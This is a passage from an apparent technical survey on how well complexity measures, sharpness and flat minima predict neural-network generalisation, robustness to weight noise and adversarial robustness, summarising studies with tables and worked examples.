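The best measure, a form of sharpness, had a Ψ of 0.52. The path norm had a Ψ of 0.31, which means it put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. The parameter count had a negative Ψ because larger networks had smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what classical theory suggests.

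The spectral bound did worst, with a negative correlation for all seven settings. Deeper networks had higher bound values and smaller generalisation gaps. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but it raised the norms. The bound therefore fails to explain why the networks that generalise best do so, and choosing the network with the lowest value would usually have been a mistake. These results don't contradict the theorem, since an upper bound can be true and still be loosest for the networks that generalise best.

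### What the averages hid

Dziugaite and colleagues objected that Ψ is still an average, so a theory can score well on it while failing completely under some conditions. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, ten times each. They then compared pairs of combinations that differed in one setting, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4, and counted how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. They left out changes in the gap too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

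Each measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong on every pair of runs. Averaging over all the comparisons would have hidden these failures.

Breaking the results down by setting is more informative than the overall verdict:

- Most measures correctly predicted that the gap shrinks with more training data. Some norm-based ones failed even here, because the norms grew faster with the data than the formula's division by n could offset.
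- Depth defeated most measures in most comparisons. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some, and the failures of one that Dziugaite and colleagues examined closely were almost all on CIFAR-10.
- Width hardly affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons survived the noise filter, and every measure was almost always wrong in at least one of them.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

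Demanding success in every comparison makes sense for a theory meant to explain generalisation, but it is too strict for a developer who only wants a better guess than chance. On house-number images alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of the comparisons. In a separate test, many measures predicted the size of the generalisation gap better than a constant did, so they contain some information about it.

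### Same test error, different measure

A good complexity measure should stay roughly the same when a change in training doesn't affect the test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested this by training a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and changing one training choice at a time. They used two common optimisers, SGD with momentum and Adam.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm |
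|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵, falls steadily as training data increase |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, moves up and down |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶, falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error barely differed among the three. Dividing the path norm by the margin didn't remove the problem. Zhang and Louis made the task harder by corrupting a growing share of the training labels. As they did so, the path norm rose with one Adam learning rate and fell with another that differed by a factor of ten.

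One cause is that many modern networks rescale the numbers inside them, so multiplying the weights by a constant doesn't change the output. Zhang and Louis proved that training such a network with a steadily growing learning rate and a matching weight decay can produce exactly the same function at every step as training with a fixed learning rate, but with ever larger weights. In their experiments with growing rates, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed.

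Typical swings are smaller than in these striking cases. Zhang and Louis also took pairs of runs whose test errors were within one point of each other and computed the median factor by which each measure differed. Over six combinations of dataset and architecture, the factor was about 1.2 for the inverse margin, 1.7 for the standard PAC-Bayes measure and 2.9 for the path norm. For the spectral product it was about 10²⁸, since small differences multiply over dozens of layers. The parameter count didn't vary at all, but Zhang and Louis acknowledge that this stability doesn't make it a good measure.

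The PAC-Bayes measure has a different defect, which is that it did not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. With the architecture and training settings fixed, its values were nearly the same for handwritten digits (MNIST), images of clothing and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed.

Zhang and Louis agree that a complexity measure should respond when the choice of optimiser changes the predictions, since the optimiser affects which function a network learns. They object to measures that change when the predictions and test error stay the same. The rescaling result is the clearest evidence for this objection because rescaling provably leaves the function identical.

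### A bound on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound, due to Valle-Pérez and Louis, that never looks at the trained weights. Let P be the probability that a network of the given architecture, with random weights, happens to label the whole training set correctly. For tasks with two labels, the test error e satisfies

−ln(1 − e) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

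where δ and γ are now small permitted chances of failure, for the draw of the training data and the draw of the function. An architecture does well if its random functions often fit the data. Take 10,000 training examples and set both chances to 1%. If P is e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, the error is below 18%, and if P is e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, it is below 39%. For random labels P averages 2⁻ⁿ, because the probabilities of all 2ⁿ labellings add up to 1. The bound is then 50%, exactly what guessing achieves.

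On two-label versions of the digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 datasets, this bound was close to the true error and ranked the datasets correctly. Zhang and Louis also shuffled the pixels of the digit images. Applying the same shuffle to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, and the bound stayed at 14%. Separate shuffles for the training and test images destroyed the signal, raising test error from about 3% to about 50% and the bound to 53%.

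The bound is stable partly because it depends only on the architecture and the training data. It therefore gives the same value for two networks that differ only in optimiser, learning rate or length of training, and cannot help a developer choose between them. Zhang and Louis estimate P by treating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out how real networks adapt their internal features to the data. The guarantee applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training set, and the trained network may behave differently. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and use the bound to calibrate other measures, not to replace them.

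### When held-out labels are scarce

A few hundred labels are enough to do better than most of these measures. In the last row of Jiang and colleagues' table, estimating each network's gap with a random error of 2 points gives a Ψ of 0.49. If accuracy is around 80%, an estimate from 400 held-out images has a standard error of 2 points. A developer who labelled 400 new images would therefore have ranked these networks better than the path norm or the PAC-Bayes measure did, and would also know roughly how accurate each one is. Among the measures in the study, only sharpness did better, and the networks were all small image classifiers with nearly the same training loss.

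A developer who can't get even that many labels can use a complexity measure as weak evidence, provided the measure has already ranked similar networks correctly when the same setting changed. Most of the measures above can't support a claim about the size of the error. The function-space bound can support one for a given architecture and dataset, but not for a particular trained network.

The measures are still useful to researchers as theories to test. Their failures have shown that the size of the weights, taken alone, is mostly a by-product of how training was run.

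Every guarantee in this section, including the one for held-out accuracy, also assumes that new examples come from the training source.

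## Sharpness and performance on familiar and shifted data

Sharpness is how much a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly. One form of it was the best predictor of the generalisation gap in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Many researchers believe that trained networks with low sharpness, called flat minima, do better on new data, and some expect them to withstand distribution shift better too. The evidence for both beliefs is weaker for large networks than for small ones.

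### Three definitions

Let L(w) be the average training loss of a network with weights w, and let v be a change to the weights. Two common definitions are

worst-case sharpness = maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(w + v) − L(w)

average sharpness = mean over random v of L(w + v) − L(w)

In the first, r is the largest change allowed. In the second, v is Gaussian noise with standard deviation r in each weight.

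A third measure comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all the weights, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction. At a minimum of the loss, and for small r, average sharpness is about ½r² times the trace, and worst-case sharpness in the ℓ2 norm is about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue.

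The definitions can disagree about which of two networks is flatter. Suppose each network has two weights, and the loss curves separately along each:

| Network | Curvature along the two weights | Worst-case sharpness, r = 0.1 | Average sharpness, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| B | 60 and 60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Measuring worst-case sharpness also requires a search for the most damaging v, and the search can miss it, just as an attack on images can miss the most damaging change to the pixels. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran this search by applying the image attack Auto-PGD to weights instead of pixels.

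### Flat minima and large batches

The usual argument for flat minima assumes that the test loss is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss. A small displacement hardly changes the loss at a flat minimum but can raise it a lot at a sharp one. Another argument is that weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so they take fewer bits to describe, and networks with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better.

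Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, made the idea popular with an experiment on batch size, the number of examples that training uses for each weight update. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches containing a tenth of the training data. For sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around the weights, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. Four of the networks gave these results:

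| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper and less accurate networks every time. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noisier gradients of small batches push the weights out of sharp minima.

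However, the size of the rise in sharpness did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. Sharpness rose by a factor of 167 on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but only by a factor of 33 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by more than five points. Sharpness is even less reliable for comparing different networks. The deep CIFAR-10 network trained with large batches was the sharpest, yet it was more accurate than the shallow one trained with small batches. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and adversarial training reduced the accuracy gap, although the minima stayed relatively sharp.

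Batch size may not have been the cause either. With the same number of passes through the data, a batch ten times as large gives a tenth as many weight updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that attributed the gap to having fewer updates and eliminated it by adjusting their number.

### One function with many sharpness values

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the curvature of the loss but not the network's output.

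Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and is trained to output 1 when x = 1, with squared error as the loss. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and produce the same output for every x. The Hessian trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 for the first solution and about 200 for the second.

Dinh and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, such rescaling can raise the Hessian's largest eigenvalue without limit at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum. They also showed that this volume is infinite for every minimum of these networks except those where a whole layer is zero, so it can't distinguish between them.

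High sharpness therefore can't by itself make a network perform badly on new data. Sharpness could still predict the generalisation gap among normally trained networks if training rarely produces such lopsided weights.

### Multiplying the weights of the 100-input classifier by ten

The rescaling above leaves the outputs exactly the same. Another kind of scaling changes the outputs but leaves every decision the same. Take the 100-input classifier, with weights of 0.1, and the point where every input is 0.05. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. Multiplying all the weights by ten gives:

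| Quantity | Weights of 0.1 | Weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 5 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.0067 |
| Norm of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| Hessian trace | 0.059 | 0.0017 |
| Worst-case sharpness, ℓ2 with r = 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.0003 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate on new data, on shifted data and under attack, but the second is 35 times flatter by the Hessian trace. This is because its predictions are more confident, and the loss is nearly level where confidence is high. Continuing to train after the network classifies every training example correctly typically has the same effect, so training longer can make a network appear flatter without changing its decisions.

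### Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, addressed the rescaling objection by letting large weights change more than small ones. In its simplest form,

adaptive sharpness = maximum over v, with each |vᵢ| ≤ r · |wᵢ|, of L(w + v) − L(w)

With r = 0.1, each weight may change by 10%. In the two-weight network, the most damaging change multiplies the output by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so the loss rises by 0.21² = 0.044 for both versions. Kwon and colleagues proved that, in general, rescalings that leave the loss unchanged do not affect the size of this rise.

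Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, proposed multiplying curvature by the size of the weights. They apply the measure to a single layer, usually the last. For a layer with one output, it is

relative flatness = ‖w‖² · Hessian trace

With several outputs, the measure is a sum over all pairs of outputs s and s′. Each term is the inner product of the two outputs' weight vectors times the trace of the matching block of the Hessian. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum. For the last layer of the two-weight network, the measure is w₂² · 2w₁² = 2 in both versions.

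Multiplying the 100-input classifier's weights by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but changes both repaired measures. Adaptive sharpness falls from 0.019 to 0.0043, while relative flatness rises from 0.059 to 0.17, so they rank the two versions' sharpness in opposite orders. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this sensitivity to scale for adaptive sharpness on a linear model. They also test a remedy from Tsuzuku and co-workers, which divides each example's scores by their standard deviation across the labels. This removes the overall scale, much as the DLR loss does in attacks.

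Kwon and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better than ordinary sharpness does. Their rank correlations in the ℓ2 norm were:

| What varied between the networks | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Learning rate | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Weight decay | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Dropout | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| All four together | 0.17 | 0.64 |

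Nearly all the improvement within single settings came from weight decay, which directly changes the size of the weights. The repair worked as intended for weight decay but had little effect on the other settings.

Relative flatness has a clearer theoretical connection to performance on new data. A network's last layer multiplies its weights w by features φ(x) from the earlier layers. Changing the features by a matrix A has the same effect as changing the weights, since w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ. If the loss changes little when these weights change slightly, it also changes little when the features do, and new examples have features near those of training examples. Petzka and colleagues derive a bound on the generalisation gap from this. The bound requires that the training examples represent the data well, that the true label stays constant under small changes to the features, that the labels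 contain no noise, and that the weights are at a local minimum of the training loss.

### Evidence on familiar data

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks than earlier studies had used. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set.

- They used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. With normalised scores, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or a similar method from the rest, but the two groups didn't differ consistently in test error.
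- For 72 versions of CLIP with different fine-tuning on ImageNet, sharpness didn't identify the most accurate ones.
- The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in their random seed. No correlation exceeded 0.04.

They then returned to CIFAR-10, where earlier results had been positive, and trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers. They kept only those with at most 1% training error, so that sharpness would reflect the curvature of the loss and not its remaining slope. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, one version had a correlation of −0.68, so the sharper networks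 were usually more accurate.

Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Higher rates gave flatter networks, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. When a higher rate also improves accuracy, as it can for ResNets trained from scratch, sharpness appears to predict generalisation. Earlier studies varied several settings, such as batch size, that affect training noise much as the learning rate does, so they may have detected the same relationship several times.

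Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple model to show why no single definition of sharpness can work for all data. The model is a linear predictor whose coefficients β are each the product of two weights. With a suitable choice of scaling, its average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. A predictor with β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), at 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, at 1 against 0.5. A low sum is a good sign if the true relationship depends on a single input, whereas a low maximum is a better sign if it depends equally on many inputs.

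### Evidence on shifted data

The clearest result under distribution shift came from the CLIP networks, where sharper networks consistently had lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Andriushchenko and colleagues again attribute this to the learning rate. CLIP's original features, learned from a much larger dataset, withstand these shifts well. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate overwrites more of them and also produces a flatter network. The flatness probably does no harm in itself, but the flattest of these networks would have been a poor choice for shifted data.

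Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, studied regularisation, the methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. These included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at nearby weights as well as at the current ones. They trained ResNet-18 ten times with each method, using the same ten sets of starting weights and data orders throughout. On CIFAR-10 the averages were:

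| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 58.6% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 4,971 |

Every method made the networks sharper, and all except weight decay made them more accurate on clean and corrupted images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, however, SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered two measures of sharpness.

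Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a supporting experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Accuracy on new points stayed at 100%, but sharpness increased, because a boundary in a narrow gap must be placed more precisely.

The difference in relative flatness on CIFAR-10 may also have a simpler cause. Adding the reported generalisation gaps to the test accuracies gives training accuracies of 100% without regularisation, 99% with augmentation, and just under 98% with augmentation and SAM. A network that fits every training image with great confidence has almost no curvature, like a much-enlarged version of the 100-input classifier. The comparison therefore shows convincingly that flatness isn't necessary for good performance, but it doesn't show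 that learning a more complex function caused all of the extra sharpness.

Augmentation also improved accuracy less on corrupted images (10 points) than on clean ones (17 points). Better accuracy in general could explain the gain on corrupted images, with no effective robustness in the sense of Taori and colleagues.

### Two theorems in favour of flatness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, extended Xu and Mannor's algorithmic robustness to shifted data. With K groups of examples, losses that differ by at most t within a group, and a largest possible loss of M, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

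loss on shifted data ≤ training loss + M · D + 2t + 3M · √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples. D measures the shift by adding up, over the groups, the change in each group's share of the examples. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the training data but 50% each of the new data, D is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

A second theorem gives an upper limit on t that rises with relative flatness, so a flatter network has a lower bound on its loss. It has demanding assumptions:

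- The network has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and training adjusts only the output weights.
- The loss is convex in the network's output, and its curvature changes smoothly within each group of examples.
- In each group, the training example with the highest loss lies close to a point where the loss is lowest.

Even then, the result holds only with a probability that depends on the input dimension. Flatness lowers only the 2t term, so M · D can still be large if a shift moves many examples between groups. In one of their experiments, with 1,000 groups and 500 training examples, the last term alone is about five times the largest possible loss, so the bound guaranteed nothing about the network, although it was useful for comparison with a looser one.

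Zou and colleagues also trained small networks on rotated digits with four methods, using six random seeds for each. Flatter networks were more accurate at angles missing from training. To plot the methods together, they put the sharpness values on a common scale, which removes much of the difference between methods. Their result is therefore compatible with the CIFAR-10 experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, where flatness helped within a group of similar ResNets but not across groups.

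Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, observe that a small change to an input often has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights. So if training with augmentation keeps a network's loss low all around each training image, the loss should also stay low when the weights change slightly. Their theorem assumes that augmented images can fall anywhere within some distance of the original, and that the network reaches zero loss on all of them. It compares the least flat solutions with and without augmentation, so a particular network trained with augmentation can still be sharper than a particular one trained without it.

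In the theorem, flatness is the radius within which the loss stays constant. For ReLU networks, the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues can shrink that radius towards zero for any useful solution. The least flat solution then has a radius of practically zero with or without augmentation, so the theorem no longer favours either.

Their experiments are more informative. On CIFAR-100, five well-known augmentation methods gave these results, with lower values better in the last three columns:

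| Augmentation | Share of augmented images very close to the original | Worst-case sharpness | PAC-Bayes sharpness | Error score on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0 | 180 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 8.4 | 156 | 42.6 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 8.0 | 151 | 46.6 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 8.0 | 136 | 35.1 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 13.5 | 72 | 62.3 |
| StyleAug | 0% | 42.8 | 135 | 70.9 |

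The three methods that produce at least some nearby images gave flatter networks and fewer errors under corruption, as Yoo and Yoon predicted. But PixMix did best even though it produces far fewer nearby images than AugMix, and DeepAugment gave the flattest network by the PAC-Bayes measure without improving robustness. On PACS, which tests networks on a style of picture not used in training, StyleAug had the highest accuracy, although it produces almost no nearby images.

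These findings appear to contradict those of Mason-Williams and colleagues, but the two studies used different augmentations and mostly different measures. Yoo and Yoon measured how the loss behaves across a neighbourhood of the weights and deliberately avoided the Hessian at a single point, which relative flatness uses. The theorems give only upper bounds on loss, so they don't rule out the negative results.

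### Sharpness-aware training

A training method that aims at flatness can work even if measured sharpness predicts nothing. SAM updates the weights as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance r in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a downhill step using the second gradient.

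This takes two gradient computations for each update instead of one. ASAM, the method of Kwon and colleagues, does the same with adaptive sharpness.

*SAMSON* (Mordido, Henwood and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 reached 74.3% test accuracy with ordinary training, 75.6% with SAM and 76.9% with ASAM. On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored between 95.8% and 95.9%. The benefit of SAM and ASAM therefore depends on the task, and held-out accuracy is enough to measure it.

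Such gains don't show that flatness caused the improvement. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three cases among two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do networks trained for flatness. In the third, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but networks trained for flatness generalise well, so something other than low sharpness must be responsible. The CIFAR-10 results above, where SAM raised both accuracy and sharpness, are consistent with that. A developer can reasonably try SAM, but picking the flattest of several trained networks may not give the most accurate one.

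### Noise in the weights

Sharpness is a direct measure of robustness when the weights change after training. This happens on some energy-efficient chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Writing the weight introduces an error, each reading adds noise, and the conductance drifts over time. Mordido and colleagues model these changes by multiplying every weight by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.4, a stored weight of 0.1 typically ends up between 0.06 and 0.14.

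The type of noise determines which sharpness measure is relevant. Take the 100-input classifier at the point where 50 inputs are 1 and 50 are −0.9, which has a score of 0.5. The probability that noise flips its label is:

| Noise in each weight | Weights of 0.1 | Weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.04 | 9% | almost 0% |
| Standard deviation of 40% of the weight | 9% | 9% |

Under noise of a fixed size, the larger weights are more robust, and ordinary average sharpness is the right measure. Under noise proportional to the weights, scaling them up doesn't protect the network, and the noise used in the measurement should be proportional too. Counting errors instead of measuring loss avoids the earlier problem with confidence, because multiplying all the weights by ten then doesn't change the result.

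In some hardware, the noise depends on the largest weight in a layer, because the chip maps the layer's range of weights onto a fixed range of conductances. Mordido and colleagues base one of their baselines on measurements from a million phase-change memory devices, which imply noise of about 4% of the largest weight. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0.1, this noise is almost 40% of a typical weight. Clipping large weights during training therefore reduces the noise relative to the other weights. SAMSON, their variant of SAM, addresses the same problem by scaling the change it allows in each weight by the size of that weight relative to its layer.

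The experiments covered three networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, at noise levels up to σ = 0.4. Robustness was measured as the drop in test accuracy between no noise and the highest level, averaged over ten draws of the noise, or three for ImageNet. Networks trained with SAM, ASAM or SAMSON kept clearly more accuracy than those with ordinary training, and SAMSON generally kept the most. The differences were smaller on ImageNet, where an existing network was only fine-tuned for ten epochs. Clipping greatly improved accuracy at high noise but lowered it at little or no noise.

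Sharpness correlated strongly with the accuracy lost to random noise in the weights, but only among networks with the same training configuration, such as those trained with clipping. Even among these networks, sharpness was a proxy for the effect of noise on test accuracy, because it measured the worst case on training data. A developer who knows the noise distribution can measure that effect directly by drawing noisy copies of the weights and testing each one.

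Mordido and colleagues also used an IBM simulator, built on the same device measurements, to estimate ImageNet accuracy one year after writing the weights to a chip. SAMSON again retained the most accuracy. In the random-noise tests, they had recalibrated each network's normalisation layers on separate examples after adding noise to the weights. Recalibration can recover much of the accuracy lost to noise, so a developer whose device can't be recalibrated after delivery should leave that step out of the test.

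## Complexity and sharpness as predictors of adversarial robustness

Sharpness, weight norms and the other complexity measures are only proxies for robustness to an attacker who edits inputs. Researchers have tested all of them as predictors and reached conflicting results, partly because they were predicting different quantities.

### Robust accuracy, the robust generalisation gap and loss stability

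A measure might predict any of these:

- robust accuracy on test inputs
- the robust generalisation gap, which is the error under attack on new data minus the error under attack on the training data
- loss stability, which is whether the loss on one input stays within some amount t of its original value under every allowed change

Someone who expects attackers needs a network with high robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. The gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones mainly interests people who train networks. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. If this goes on too long, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones, which researchers call robust overfitting.

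Because the gap is a difference, a network can have a small one by doing badly on both sets of images. An undefended network that fails on every attacked image, in training and in testing, has a gap of zero. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in many ways with ε = 8/255, and three of them show how the gap can mislead:

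| Training method | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 52.1 points |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 43.3% | 40.9 points |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 53.9% | 41.4% | 12.5 points |

The TRADES network was more robust than the Entropy-SGD network, although its gap was more than three times as large.

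The size of a change in loss doesn't determine whether the predicted label changes. With two labels, if the correct label's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction flips but the loss rises by only 0.04. If it falls from 0.999 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.51 but the prediction stays correct. The word "flat" is also confusing because *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses it for a loss that changes little around an input, not around the weights.

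### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, ran a counterpart to Jiang and colleagues' study for networks under attack. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps in training, optimiser, batch size, augmentation, use of extra data and early stopping (ending training before robust overfitting sets in). Some networks had no defence. They evaluated the networks against 10-step PGD with ε = 8/255, and the gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points.

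They computed each measure on the training images, then its Kendall rank correlation with the gap and with test accuracy under attack:

| Measure | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Worst-case sharpness of the clean loss | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Average sharpness of the loss under attack | −0.36 | −0.42 |
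| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.17 |

The probability margin is the correct label's probability minus the highest probability of a wrong label. Networks with wide margins on attacked training images had larger robust generalisation gaps, but they were also more accurate on attacked test images. Kim and colleagues conclude that widening the margin beyond some point harms robust generalisation. In their data, test accuracy under attack was high when the average loss on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, so pushing the loss below that range may do harm.

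However, much of the 0.79 follows from how the gap is calculated. The gap is the test error minus the training error under attack, and a wide margin on attacked training images means that this training error is low. Regressions in Kim and colleagues' study support this explanation. Those that predicted the gap from the loss on attacked training images plus one other measure accounted for 86% to 91% of its variation. The same method accounted for at most 48% of the variation in test accuracy under attack.

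The input-gradient norm is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over clean training images. Kim and colleagues grouped networks with similar loss on attacked training images, to remove most of that loss's influence on the gap. Within these groups, the input-gradient norm had a correlation of −0.35 with the gap, the strongest of any measure, so it adds information that the training loss doesn't provide.

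Surprisingly, networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps, even though a large gradient means that a small change to the input can change the loss a lot. One likely reason is that small gradients also come from very confident predictions on the training images. For example, multiplying the 100-input classifier's weights by ten cuts the gradient norm at a score of 0.5 from 0.38 to 0.07 without changing any decision. The result doesn't justify training for large gradients, since networks with larger gradients were slightly less accurate on attacked test images.

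Worst-case sharpness, the rise in clean loss when the weights move a distance of 0.1, was almost useless as a predictor of the gap. Among networks trained without early stopping that had low loss on attacked training images, the flatter ones had larger gaps. With early stopping, the correlation was close to zero.

One flatness measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the robust generalization gap, but this fell to 0.26 when Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. The measure is based on how much random noise the weights can take before the error under attack rises by 10 percentage points. An undefended network already fails on nearly every attacked image, so no amount of noise can add 10 points. Such a network therefore counts as very flat and also has a gap near zero, which raises the correlation.

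### Simpson's paradox and the check on RobustBench

Jiang and colleagues computed correlations within groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then averaged them. Kim and colleagues found that under attack these correlations varied so much between groups that the average was not very informative. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because the number of attack steps took only two values. Each group in which only that setting varied therefore had two networks, whose correlation can only be 1 or −1. Kim and colleagues added another average, which fixes one setting, such as the architecture, and compares all the networks that share it.

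Their reason was Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a norm and the gap have these values:

| Network | Architecture | Norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 50 | 20 points |
| B | small | 100 | 40 points |
| C | large | 140 | 10 points |
| D | large | 200 | 30 points |

Within each architecture, the network with the higher norm has the larger gap. Across all four networks, the higher norm goes with the larger gap in three of the six pairs and with the smaller gap in the other three, so the correlation is zero.

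The norms in this example match a real case in the study, where the logarithm of a product of layer norms ranged from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for a wider network. Its correlation with the gap was 0.18 overall and 0.37 among networks with the same architecture. Another measure, boundary thickness, describes how gradually a network's output changes between an image and its adversarial version. Its correlation with the gap was −0.02 overall but strongly negative among networks that all used basic adversarial training.

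Kim and colleagues then examined more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Four margin and loss measures and the input-gradient norm had correlations of at least 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets. The path norm was again predictive only when the architecture was fixed. On CIFAR-100, its correlation was 0.09 overall and 0.55 within architectures.

A 10-step attack can overstate robustness, but running AutoAttack on all the networks would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. On 30 RobustBench models, the gaps under AutoAttack were almost linear in the gaps under PGD, with two exceptions. The main correlations are probably sound, then, but the gap for a single unusual defence could still be very misleading.

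Network size was no better a predictor here than on clean data. Parameter count had a correlation of −0.03 with the gap, though the comparison included only three architectures. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that extra depth and width didn't greatly increase the gap in networks adversarially trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, contrary to what traditional bounds suggest. Theorists are still refining such bounds. *S2O* (2026), for example, derives a PAC-Bayes bound on robust generalisation that depends on correlations between the weights.

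### Flatness of the loss under attack

Stutz and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about flatness, using a different measurement. Let R(w) be the average loss under attack of a network with weights w. Then

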